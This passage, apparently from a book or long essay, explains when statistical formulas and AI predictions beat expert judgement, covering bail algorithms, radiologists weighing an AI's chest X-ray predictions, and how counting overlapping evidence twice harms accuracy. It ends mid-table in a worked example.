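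A formula fitted to an expert's estimates can be more accurate than the expert. Suppose that patients stay in hospital two days for each complication they have. A doctor's rule is two days per complication plus one, so she is biased by a day. Her estimates are also noisy, and each is two days higher or lower than her rule depending on her mood. Her errors are therefore +3 days or −1 day, and if both are equally common, her average squared error is (9 + 1) / 2 = 5, which is the bias squared (1) plus the noise squared (4). A line fitted to many of her estimates averages out the noise and recovers her rule, so its squared error is only the 1 that comes from her bias.

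Now suppose that she shifted her estimates by two days because of how patients looked, rather than because of her mood. She added two days for patients who looked frail and subtracted two for those who looked robust, and frail patients really do stay two days longer and robust ones two days less. Her squared error is then 1. The formula, which uses only complications, misses by −1 day or +3 days, so its squared error averages 5. Replacing an expert with a formula that copies her usual rule improves predictions when her departures from the rule are noise, but makes them worse when those departures carry information about the outcome.

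Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects:

expert's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Accuracy here is the correlation with the true diagnosis. Rₑ is the accuracy of the best linear formula, G is how closely the expert's implicit formula matches it, and Rₛ is how consistently the expert follows that implicit formula. C measures whether the expert's departures from the implicit formula pick up anything the best formula misses. The accuracy of the model of the expert is G × Rₑ.

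For the average psychologist in the study, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The psychologist's inconsistency reduces this to 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24, and departures from the model add back about 0.05, for a total of 0.29 (Goldberg reports 0.28, and rounding accounts for the difference). The departures contained some insight, but not enough to offset the accuracy lost to inconsistency.

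Replacing a judge with a model of that judge improves accuracy only slightly when the judge is an expert. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 52 tasks from 35 studies, most of which used written case descriptions. The models raised the correlation with the truth by 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. When experts already follow their own rule consistently, a model has little noise to remove. Averaging several experts also removes noise. In Goldberg's data, the average of all 29 psychologists (0.35) beat the typical model of one psychologist (0.31), but averaging them requires all 29 to judge every case.

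In Dawes's table, random weights did about as well as the models of experts in two of the four studies and better in the other two. The models' success therefore owed little to the experts' skill in weighing the facts.

### The broken leg

All these comparisons give the expert and the formula the same facts, but experts at work usually know things the formula doesn't. Meehl himself gave the standard example. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should drop the 90% estimate, even though the formula is a good one. It doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred in the data used to build it.

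A broken leg justifies overruling the formula because it is easy to verify and makes the outcome almost certain. Most of experts' reasons for making an exception are weaker. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote in 1989 that clinicians who could see a formula's prediction and overrule it usually did worse than the formula, because they found too many exceptions.

Overruling an accurate formula is risky because most of its answers are right. Suppose a formula gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and an expert reverses it on 10. If she picks the 10 no better than at random, she spoils 8 correct answers and repairs 2 on average, and the score falls to 74. She breaks even only if the formula is wrong in half the cases she reverses, although it is wrong in only a fifth of cases overall. A mildly useful hunch could still improve a probability estimate, for example by moving it from 80% to 70%,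 but it shouldn't reverse a decision.

### Bail and the people nobody released

Judges in American bail hearings decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and they see the defendant in person. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested whether seeing the defendant helps judges enough to outperform an algorithm. They used more than 750,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 and trained an algorithm on the defendants' records to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk New York law allowed judges to consider.

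Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues projected that releasing defendants in order of predicted risk could cut crime, in which they included missed court dates, by about 25% with no more people in jail, or cut the number in jail by about 42% with no more crime. They also built a model of the judges, as Goldberg had done with psychologists, and it too outperformed the people it imitated. The judges' inconsistency outweighed any benefit they got from seeing defendants.

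The projections depend on solving the selective labels problem: a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that defendant. For example, judges might jail most young defendants but release those whose parents come to the hearing, and those released might mostly return for trial. An algorithm that uses age but not parents' attendance would then rate all young defendants as safe. It would seem to outperform the judges because it lacked information they had.

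Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around the lack of outcomes for jailed defendants by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that chance largely decides which judge a defendant gets. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, 18 of whom miss their court date, while strict judges release 80 of a similar 100, 14 of whom miss it. The algorithm then picks 10 of the lenient judges' 90 to jail. If 6 of those 10 were among the 18, the remaining 80 have 12 missed dates, compared with 14 for the strict judges. Every outcome in this comparison is on record because the algorithm chooses only among defendants the lenient judges released.

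The method can only test jailing more people than lenient judges did, because it can't show what would have happened if the people those judges jailed had been released. The researchers estimated those outcomes from released defendants with similar records, so the headline projections of 25% and 42% are simulations. The projections also assume that the algorithm's ranking decides every case, whereas in real courts a judge receives the score and can ignore it.

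### Judges who overrule a score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic region where judges saw a score and a recommendation to release or detain, and often went against it. They compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at that judge's own release rate. If a judge who released 75% of defendants did better than releasing the 75% with the lowest scores, her overrides had improved on the algorithm. This separates leniency from skill, because a judge who differs from the algorithm only in preferring to release more people will match it once the rates are equal.

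The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. For example, if judges who release 80% of defendants below a certain score see misconduct in 10% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 11%, extending the line to a judge who releases everyone below that score gives an estimated misconduct rate of 12%. The researchers did this at many score levels and got similar results with other ways of extending the line and other definitions of misconduct.

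Judges' overrides raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than a coin toss. The 10% who beat the algorithm were no more experienced than the others and did not differ in political affiliation, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

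The two groups of judges used the facts in the file in much the same way and overrode the score about equally often, but they used private information differently. In a survey about setting money bail, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the weaker judges put far more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. The increase was concentrated among defendants who resembled people arrested for such crimes, as one would expect from judging by representativeness.

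A court could therefore lose accuracy either by forbidding all overrides, which would block the useful ones made by the 10%, or by letting every judge override. The court needs records of outcomes to tell the two groups apart, because a judge's experience doesn't show which group the judge belongs to.

### What changed when courts adopted scores

Virginia began giving judges risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that defendants with high scores then got longer sentences than before and those with low scores got shorter ones. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

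Judges' goals were part of the explanation. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raised risk scores, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy, and the judges remained lenient with young defendants. These decisions count as errors if reoffending is the only measure, so Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies may have overestimated judges' mistakes. This objection is weaker for bail, where the law limits judges to considering the risk of misconduct, but it applies wherever professionals legitimately pursue more than one goal.

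Scores can also change decisions without improving anyone's prediction. The economist Alex Albright studied a reform in Kentucky under which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that the recommendations changed the judges' decisions even though the predictions of risk behind them stayed the same. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's interpretation is that a judge who can point to the recommendation bears less of the blame if the defendant goes on to commit a crime.

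Public pressure can also make experts more likely to follow a statistical rule. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon after it. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. How often judges follow a score is therefore a poor guide to whether the score has improved their decisions.

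A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests that risk scores are not always more accurate than judges. The court decided at random whether a judge would see a defendant's score. Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that seeing the score did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail, and that following the score alone would have been less accurate than leaving the judge to decide. Judges may be right to ignore a weak score like this one, a simple points system based on nine facts and much less elaborate than the algorithm Kleinberg and colleagues trained on New York's records.

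### Why people reject formulas, and why they accept them

Dawes knew of a hospital that used Goldberg's formula to tell psychosis from neurosis, but stopped because it made obvious errors. The formula was more accurate than the clinicians who replaced it, but they noticed or minded their own errors less.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reproduced this in the laboratory in 2015 and called it algorithm aversion. In most of their experiments, participants used application data to predict how well students would do on a business degree. They could then tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had seen no forecasts, even if they had also watched it outperform the person. People lost confidence in the model more quickly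 than in a human who made the same mistake.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the opposite and called it algorithm appreciation. Participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answers. Everyone got the same advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Those who thought it came from an algorithm moved their answers further towards it.

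Differences in what participants knew explain much of the conflict. Logg's participants had no feedback on the algorithm's performance, while Dietvorst's avoided the model only after seeing it err. People seem to trust algorithms with numerical questions at first, then turn away from them after seeing mistakes. In Logg's experiments, the preference for the algorithm also weakened when participants chose between its estimate and their own, which is the choice an expert usually faces.

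Logg and her colleagues found that national security professionals gave less weight to advice on forecasting questions than members of the public did, whatever its source, and made less accurate forecasts as a result. Radiologists also tend to give an AI's predictions too little weight. An expert who works with a system for years will see it make many mistakes, so aversion to the system is the more likely long-run problem unless someone also tracks the expert's mistakes. Dawes recommended keeping careful records of clinicians' own predictions, made before the outcome was known.

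Dawes also thought that people judge formulas against an impossible standard. A dean objected to the Oregon formula because its correlation with later ratings was only 0.4, against 0.2 for the committee, and said that "twice nothing is nothing". The formula explained 16% of the variation in ratings and the committee 4% (the squares of the correlations). Dawes replied that the dean was assuming someone could predict the other 84%, when much of it may be due to chance.

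### Overrides outside the courtroom

Studies in other professions mostly resemble the results for bail judges. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which the managers who most often overrode a job test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. They also cite a study of doctors treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which found that differences in how much patients stood to benefit did not justify most departures from the guidelines. However, doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, possibly because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

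Child protection offers better evidence of useful overrides. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a risk score helps staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A software fault caused errors in some of the scores, and nobody had told the staff. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Staff could look up the family's records and hear what the caller said, so a badly mistaken score could seem odd to them, just as the 90% prediction would seem odd to someone who had seen the professor's broken leg.

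Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised whether child protection workers saw a risk score. Children whose cases came with the score had about 30% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. This was not because workers followed the score closely. Notes of their discussions suggest that, with the score summarising a family's history, they paid more attention to other details in the report.

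## How experts weigh an AI's prediction against their own view

Studies of overrides show whether an expert was right to depart from a score, but rarely how much weight the expert gave it, because a court or agency file holds one decision, made after the official had seen everything. To measure that weight, researchers need the expert's estimates for the same case with and without the machine's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues collected such pairs from radiologists, first publishing the results in 2023 and revising the analysis in August 2026.

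### The radiology experiment

The 227 radiologists worked remotely. Most read scans for companies that serve American hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. They read chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospital. For each possible finding, such as an airspace opacity (a cloudy patch in the lung), they set a slider to the probability that it was present. They also said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

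All the radiologists saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and published in 2019. Before starting, the radiologists studied 50 examples of its output and had to answer correctly that it did not use the clinical history. They therefore knew that its predictions came from the same X-ray they were looking at.

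Someone who reads an X-ray twice may remember the first reading, so the researchers ran three versions of the experiment. In one, 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each condition, and never saw a patient twice. In another, the Vietnamese radiologists read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The other 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Only in the last two versions did the same radiologist read the same patient with and without the AI, which is needed to measure how much weight radiologists give the AI's prediction and their own view.

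Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors mostly run the existing tests on patients they already suspect are ill. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai hospital in New York to read every case with its clinical history. The experiment counted a finding as present if the average of the specialists' five probabilities was above 50%, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those specialists.

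### Help in some cases and harm in others

The AI's AUC of 0.85 was higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined each radiologist's estimate with the AI's prediction reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that the AI's prediction lacked.

Showing them the AI's prediction did not produce this gain. Without the clinical history or the AI's prediction, their probabilities differed from the specialists' verdict by 22.6 percentage points on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced this difference by 0.9 points. Seeing the AI's prediction increased it by 0.3 points, which is not distinguishable from zero, and the margin of error rules out an average improvement of more than about half a point. Reading with the AI also took about 4% longer.

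The AI's predictions shrank the gap between the radiologists' estimates and its own by 18%. In a survey afterwards, only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate and only 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. A $120 bonus for accuracy, offered to some of them at random, made no significant difference.

The average effect was roughly zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, seeing its prediction brought radiologists' assessments closer to those of the specialists. When its prediction was in the middle of the scale, seeing it made their assessments worse. The predictions helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that there was nothing to find. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it.

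Someone following Bayes' rule would not have done worse with the AI's prediction, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists had combined that prediction with their own view.

### Grether's formula

They used a formula that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980 to study judgement by representativeness. It generalises the addition in log-odds that solves the mammography problem:

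log-odds after advice = b × (the AI's evidence) + d × (the expert's own log-odds)

The last term is the expert's opinion before seeing the AI's output, on the log-odds scale. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its output is when the finding is present than when it is absent. Suppose a finding is present in 15% of X-rays and the AI is well calibrated. An output of 41% then raises the odds of the finding from 15:85 to 41:59, or about fourfold, so the AI's evidence is about log 4.

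The weights b and d describe how the expert combines these quantities. If both are 1, and the evidence term accounts for what the expert already knows, the formula is Bayes' rule. If b is below 1, the expert updates less than the evidence warrants. If d is below 1, the expert gives too little weight to their own opinion, which moves their judgement towards even odds. Completely neglecting the base rate in the mammography problem would correspond to a d of zero. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when b is smaller than d, and automation bias when b is larger.

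For the radiologists, they estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. Take a radiologist who thinks a finding 20% likely and then sees AI evidence of four to one in favour. Her own odds are 1 to 4, so her log-odds are −1.39, and the AI's evidence is +1.39. If the evidence is independent of hers and she weighs both in full, they cancel and she should say 50%. With the estimated weights she gets

0.26 × 1.39 + 0.88 × (−1.39) = −0.86

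which is a probability of about 30%. She moves ten points when she should move thirty.

### Why too little weight cannot explain the harm

An expert who gives the AI too little weight loses some of the benefit of its advice, but if d is 1, she cannot end up worse off than she would be without it. She starts from her own estimate and moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Her decision changes if this move takes her across the threshold for acting. The full move would also have taken her across, so the evidence supports every change in her decision.

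The radiologists' follow-up choices imply that the typical radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold for follow-up at odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. Suppose the radiologist who starts at 20% gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 (b) and her own view a weight of 1 (d). Evidence of four to one raises her estimate to 26%, so she still doesn't follow up. Evidence of twenty to one raises it to 35%, so she does, though giving that evidence full weight would have raised it to 83%.

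Giving an AI's prediction too much weight can lead an expert to the wrong decision. A radiologist who starts with a 10% probability of disease and sees an AI prediction that is four-to-one evidence for disease should end at 31%, below the threshold for a follow-up. If she gives the prediction one and a half times its proper weight, she reaches 47% and orders a follow-up that the evidence does not support.

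The estimated d was 0.88. A value below 1 pulls an expert's probability towards even odds, which can cause some harm by itself. If the AI's evidence is neutral, a radiologist who starts at 32% should stay there, but she moves to 34%, which is high enough for her to act. This affects only people who start between about 31% and 33%, so it cannot account for much of the harm.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. They call this signal dependence neglect, a general form of correlation neglect. The predictions and readings were related even among cases with the same verdict from the specialists, where radiologists who had not seen the AI's output gave higher probabilities when that output was higher.

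An AI output of 30% can lead a radiologist to raise her estimate when she should lower it. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 X-rays show a certain finding. The radiologist sees a suspicious shadow on 200 of them, and 100 of those 200 have the finding, so when she sees a shadow she correctly estimates 50%. The AI outputs 30% for 140 of the X-rays, and 42 of those have the finding, so 30% is also correct. She sees a shadow on 100 of those 140, and 35 of the 100 have the finding. In these cases she should therefore lower her estimate from 50% to 35%.

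If she treats the AI as independent, she compares its 30% with the base rate of 15% and counts it as evidence in favour, at odds of about 2.4 to one. If she gave this evidence full weight, her estimate would rise from 50% to 71%. With the radiologists' estimated weights, it rises to 56%. This is the wrong comparison, because 30% is a low output for an X-ray with a shadow on it, even though it is high for an X-ray picked at random.

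The radiologists showed this pattern when the AI's output was between 20% and 60%. They reported higher probabilities with the AI than without it, whereas a Bayesian would have reported lower ones. Agarwal and colleagues fitted three versions of the formula, one in which radiologists ignore the overlap and two in which they allow for it to different degrees. Only the version that ignores the overlap reproduced the increase, and statistical tests clearly favoured it over the others.

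To find where the harm occurred, they also calculated how far, and in which direction, the AI's evidence in each reading would move someone who ignored the overlap and someone who allowed for it. In 22.5% of readings the two directions were opposite, and the AI moved radiologists 4.2 points further from the specialists. In 25.1%, ignoring the overlap gave the right direction without overstating the evidence, and the AI moved radiologists 9.5 points closer. In the remaining 52.4%, ignoring the overlap gave the right direction but overstated the evidence, and the AI moved radiologists 3.2 points further away. Weighted by how often each occurred, these effects nearly cancel, so the average effect is about zero.

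Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This does not fit the simpler explanation either, that they fear being sued for a miss and so only raise their estimates after seeing the AI.

The formula describes what radiologists reported but doesn't establish why. They may have treated the AI as independent, but anchoring could produce some of the same changes. A radiologist who starts at 10% and sees an AI prediction of 30% would raise her estimate in either case. The explanations differ for the radiologist in the example, who starts at 50% and sees 30%. Anchoring would lower her estimate towards 30%, while treating the AI as independent would raise it.

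### A 2019 classifier and a standard made of opinions

The specialists' verdict is the weakest part of the experiment, because five experts can make the same mistake. Agarwal and colleagues tried other standards, including one built from the participants' own readings without the AI. By those standards, the AI was better than only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, compared with 78% by the specialists' verdict. Depending on the standard, the AI's average effect ranged from bringing radiologists 0.6 points closer to it to moving them 1.9 points further away. The finding that confident outputs helped radiologists and uncertain ones harmed them was more consistent across standards.

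The gain from clinical history is less certain. The five specialists who set the standard had also read the history, so reading it was likely to bring a radiologist's answers closer to theirs, whether or not it made those answers more accurate. When the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray, the history did not help.

Radiologists may also use the probability scale in their own way. On average, they put the chance of a finding at 23%, while the specialists found one in about 15% of cases. Agarwal and colleagues therefore converted each radiologist's stated probabilities into how often findings had actually occurred at those probabilities, then re-estimated the weights. The table applies each set of estimates to the earlier case, in which the expert's own view is 20% and the AI's evidence is four to one.

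| Estimates | Weight on the AI (b) | Weight on own view (d) | Probability after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight on both | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Two main findings | 0.26 | 0.88 | 30% |
| All findings with an AI prediction | 0.26 | 1.07 | 25% |
| Two main findings, reports recalibrated | 0.60 | 0.64 | 49% |

After recalibration, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence almost the same weight as their own, and they gave both too little weight. In the worked case, these two errors happen to offset each other. The size of the automation neglect therefore depends heavily on whether one takes radiologists' stated probabilities at face value. Recalibration did not change the finding that radiologists neglect shared evidence, because the version of the formula that ignores the overlap still fitted best.

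CheXpert is old and gives only a probability for each finding. Experts who move only a quarter of the way towards an AI's prediction lose more accuracy when the AI is better. The experiment also gave radiologists no feedback on whether the AI had been right, so it can't show how the weight they give its predictions would change over months of use. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to generative AI, which can explain its predictions and answer questions. The readings had no consequences for patients, but that probably matters less than the other limitations, because the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had read the same X-rays for Stanford.

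### When the AI's reliability is unknown

Many systems give a verdict without a probability, such as a flag on a suspicious payment. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how people respond to such advice (a "DGP" is a data-generating process, here whatever produces the advice). In their experiment, 377 Americans recruited online looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then labelled the face "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. Half of the participants were told that the assistant was right about 76% of the time, and how often it was right for each age group, while the rest were told nothing about it.

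Participants left their estimate unchanged in 78.6% of the 60,252 cases. If estimates above 50% are counted as "over 21", their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, while copying the assistant every time would have given 76.3%. Like the radiologists, they gave the AI less weight (an estimated 0.51) than their own view (0.78), but their task required no expertise that could have justified this.

Telling participants how accurate the assistant was made little difference to how they revised their estimates. At the end, those who had read that it was right 76% of the time put its accuracy at 68%, and those who had not been told put it at 67%. Publishing a system's accuracy is therefore unlikely to correct the weight people give its predictions, at least when they get no feedback on each case.

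Kovach and colleagues also found that Grether's formula described their participants poorly. Under the formula, people close to certainty should hardly move, because it takes a lot of evidence to move far from a log-odds of −3.7 (a probability of about 2.5%), but these people moved most. Participants who put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less, and at 2.5% on average, raised it to 32% when the assistant contradicted them, while the fitted formula takes someone at 2.5% to only about 10%. Participants whose estimate was just on the other side of 50% from the assistant's verdict moved only about 8 points. When the assistant agreed with a confident participant, the estimate barely changed.

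A simpler rule predicted new answers better than Grether's formula. Under this rule, people keep their estimate if the AI's verdict agrees with their own view and move part of the way to 50% if it contradicts them. The fitted value was 56% of the way, so a person who starts at 2.5% ends at 29%. The rule has one adjustable number and captured 91% of the predictable variation in the answers, while this version of Grether's formula has three and captured 42%. The formula was still the better description for about a third of people.

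The radiology estimates still stand. The radiologists saw a probability for each finding, and when Agarwal and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve to their data, it was close to the straight-line formula. But people who go from 2.5% to 32% on the advice of an assistant that is wrong a quarter of the time either were never as sure as they said or are giving far too little weight to their own view. By Bayes' rule, the assistant's error rates would justify a rise to about 7% if its errors were independent of theirs. An average weight on the AI can hide this, because the same people may underuse advice in most cases and overreact to it in a few.

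### Who gains from advice

How far an expert should move towards an AI's prediction depends on how reliable the expert is, which the expert has to judge. Imagine two doctors who are each right 70% of the time on a certain kind of case. One says she is 70% sure of her diagnosis and the other says he is 95% sure. An AI then provides four-to-one evidence against each diagnosis. The first doctor's odds fall from 7:3 to 7:12, a probability of 37%, and she changes her mind. The second doctor's odds fall from 19:1 to 19:4, a probability of 83%, and he keeps his diagnosis. Both doctors updated correctly on the AI's evidence, and the second kept his diagnosis only because he had overestimated his own accuracy.

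Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested this with the same 160 photographs before the experiment with the verdicts. Their 732 participants gave the probability that each person was over 21, and 493 of them saw an AI's probability for half of the photographs. The researchers used photographs without AI help to measure each participant's ability, which was the share of answers on the right side of 50%, and calibration, which was the gap between average confidence and that share. Someone who is 76% sure on average and right 65% of the time has a gap of 11 points. About 80% of participants were overconfident.

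The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Less able people gained more, as expected, because they had more to learn from it. Among people of equal ability, those with better calibration also gained more, by about 1.4 points per standard deviation of calibration. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained nearly 10 points. Overconfident people's losses came mostly from rejecting the AI when it was right, and underconfident people's from following it when it was wrong. Even with help, 68% of participants did worse than they would have by always copying the AI.

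Low ability and poor calibration tended to go together, so the people who stood to gain most from the AI often failed to benefit. Caplin and colleagues estimated that the AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers by 34%, and would have narrowed it by 61% if everyone had known their own ability. The 61% is a projection, because nobody in the experiment was trained in calibration.

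Guessing ages takes no training, so it was unclear whether this would hold for professionals. Feiyang Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 that neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted which radiologists benefited from it. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists and considered accuracy and calibration together. For each patient, he measured a radiologist's accuracy and calibration on that radiologist's other patients, so that a single bad reading couldn't make the radiologist look both weak and much improved by the AI.

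Radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.69 points less from the AI than others with the same calibration. Those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more than others with the same accuracy. Calibration alone did not predict how much radiologists gained, because well-calibrated radiologists made better use of the AI but also tended to be more accurate and so to need it less.

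These effects are small, but large compared with the average gain of half a percentage point on Martin's measure, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Accuracy is so high because most of the 15 findings he counted are rare, so a radiologist who reports none of them is usually right. He estimates that a radiologist one standard deviation below average in accuracy and one above average in calibration would gain roughly 1.7 points, while one with the opposite traits would lose about 0.7.

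The result for calibration is less solid than the one for accuracy. Martin found an effect in the same direction in every group of radiologists, but in several groups, including the largest, it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect also weakened when he used a finer measure, which compares stated probabilities with outcomes at each level of the scale. On the simple measure, a doctor who is overconfident about pneumonia and equally underconfident about fractures can look perfectly calibrated. Martin, who also worked on both studies of age guessing, did not register this analysis in advance, and he describes the results as associations. Calibrated radiologists may differ from others in ways he could not measure, so his data cannot show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would improve their use of the AI.

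## Counting the same evidence twice

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment seem to have made a mistake called correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they rest on shared evidence. People who do this count the shared evidence twice, so even accurate advice can make their judgement worse.

### Four computers and three intermediaries

Correlation neglect is hard to prove in a hospital because nobody knows how much of the AI's evidence the doctor already has. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, avoided this problem by creating the overlap themselves. They asked people, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, made independent and equally reliable guesses. Some participants saw all four guesses. Others saw A's guess and messages from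 three intermediaries, each of which had averaged A's guess with that of one other computer. All participants knew how their messages were produced and had to pass a quiz on it before starting.

In one round the container held 10 items and the computers guessed 12, 9, 10 and 0. The best estimate from these guesses is their average, 7.75. Participants with intermediaries saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, where each of the last three numbers is the average of 12 and another computer's guess. They could work out the original guesses from these averages. For example, 10.5 is the average of 12 and 9. Simply averaging the four messages gives 9.88, because the guess of 12 then has a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. The median answer was 8 among participants who saw the separate guesses and 9.1 among those who saw the overlapping messages.

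Answers shifted significantly toward double counting in nine of the ten rounds. Double counting cost participants about €2.70 each, nearly half of the average payment for accuracy. Enke and Zimmermann also scored each participant from 0 (fully allows for the overlap) to 1 (ignores it). The median score was 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 with separate guesses. Most people either handled the overlap correctly or ignored it almost completely, with few in between.

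Double counting makes estimates follow computer A's guess too closely, so they are too high when A happens to guess high and too low when it guesses low. These errors cancel out on average. By the usual formula for the variance of an average, averaging the four messages gives an expected squared error 75% larger than averaging the four guesses.

Tripling the payment made people take longer but did not reduce the neglect. Neglect disappeared in a version with two computers and one intermediary, though this is a weak test, since the intermediary's message was already the right answer. It returned when the experimenters kept the two computers but sent two more messages, which required no extra calculation, so the arithmetic was not the main obstacle. Other participants switched between separate and overlapping messages from round to round and were told to check which kind they were getting.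 This cut the average neglect score from 0.54 to 0.29. Evidently, many people who can correct for overlap don't notice that they need to. A doctor working with an AI usually isn't told which features of the case it has used, so she is in a worse position than these students.

### What the AI adds and what misuse costs

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out when double counting outweighs the value of an AI's advice. They split the effect of assistance into two parts:

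improvement from assistance = value of what the AI adds − penalty for misusing it

The improvement is the expert's expected error without the AI minus her expected error with it. The value is how much her expected error would fall if she combined the AI's output with her own knowledge according to Bayes' rule. With squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between her assisted estimate and the one Bayes' rule would give. Neither the value nor the penalty can be negative, so assistance harms her exactly when the penalty is larger. The equation holds for any way of misusing the AI, including giving it too little weight.

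How much an AI adds depends on what the expert already knows, and the AI's accuracy can be a poor guide to it. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient and the other's view is unknown, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. But if the AI responds to the same symptom as the doctor and flags exactly the same patients, its flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who neglects the overlap will believe the chance is 83% and may start a treatment that the evidence does not support.

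### A worked example

To measure overlap, Amin and colleagues picture the evidence about a case as a pool of separate clues, all equally reliable. The expert has some of them and the AI has some. The overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's clues that the expert already has:

overlap = clues that both have / clues that the AI has

At 0, everything the AI contributes is new to the expert, and at 1 she already has all of it.

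Precision measures how reliable evidence is. It equals 1 divided by the expected squared error of an estimate based on that evidence alone, and the precisions of independent evidence add up. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each estimating how long a patient will stay in hospital. The doctor has four clues and the AI has two, each with a precision of 1. What everyone knows about such patients (the prior) also has a precision of 1. Working alone, the doctor has an expected squared error of 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.200, and the AI has one of 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.333.

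If she treats the AI's estimate as independent of hers, she believes she has seven pieces of evidence and gives each a weight of one seventh. But if one of the AI's two clues is also hers, there are only six pieces, and the shared one gets two sevenths. Each piece has an expected squared error of 1, so the error of her estimate is the sum of the squared weights, (5 × 1 + 4) / 49 = 0.184. A clue that she counts twice contributes 4 to the sum, where two separate clues would contribute 2. Every shared clue therefore adds 2, which gives the general formula:

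assisted expert's error = (T + 2 × overlap × AI's precision) / T²

T is the sum of the three precisions, here 7.

| Overlap | Error if she combines correctly | Value of what the AI adds | Penalty for double counting | Her actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.143 | 0.057 | 0 | 0.143 |
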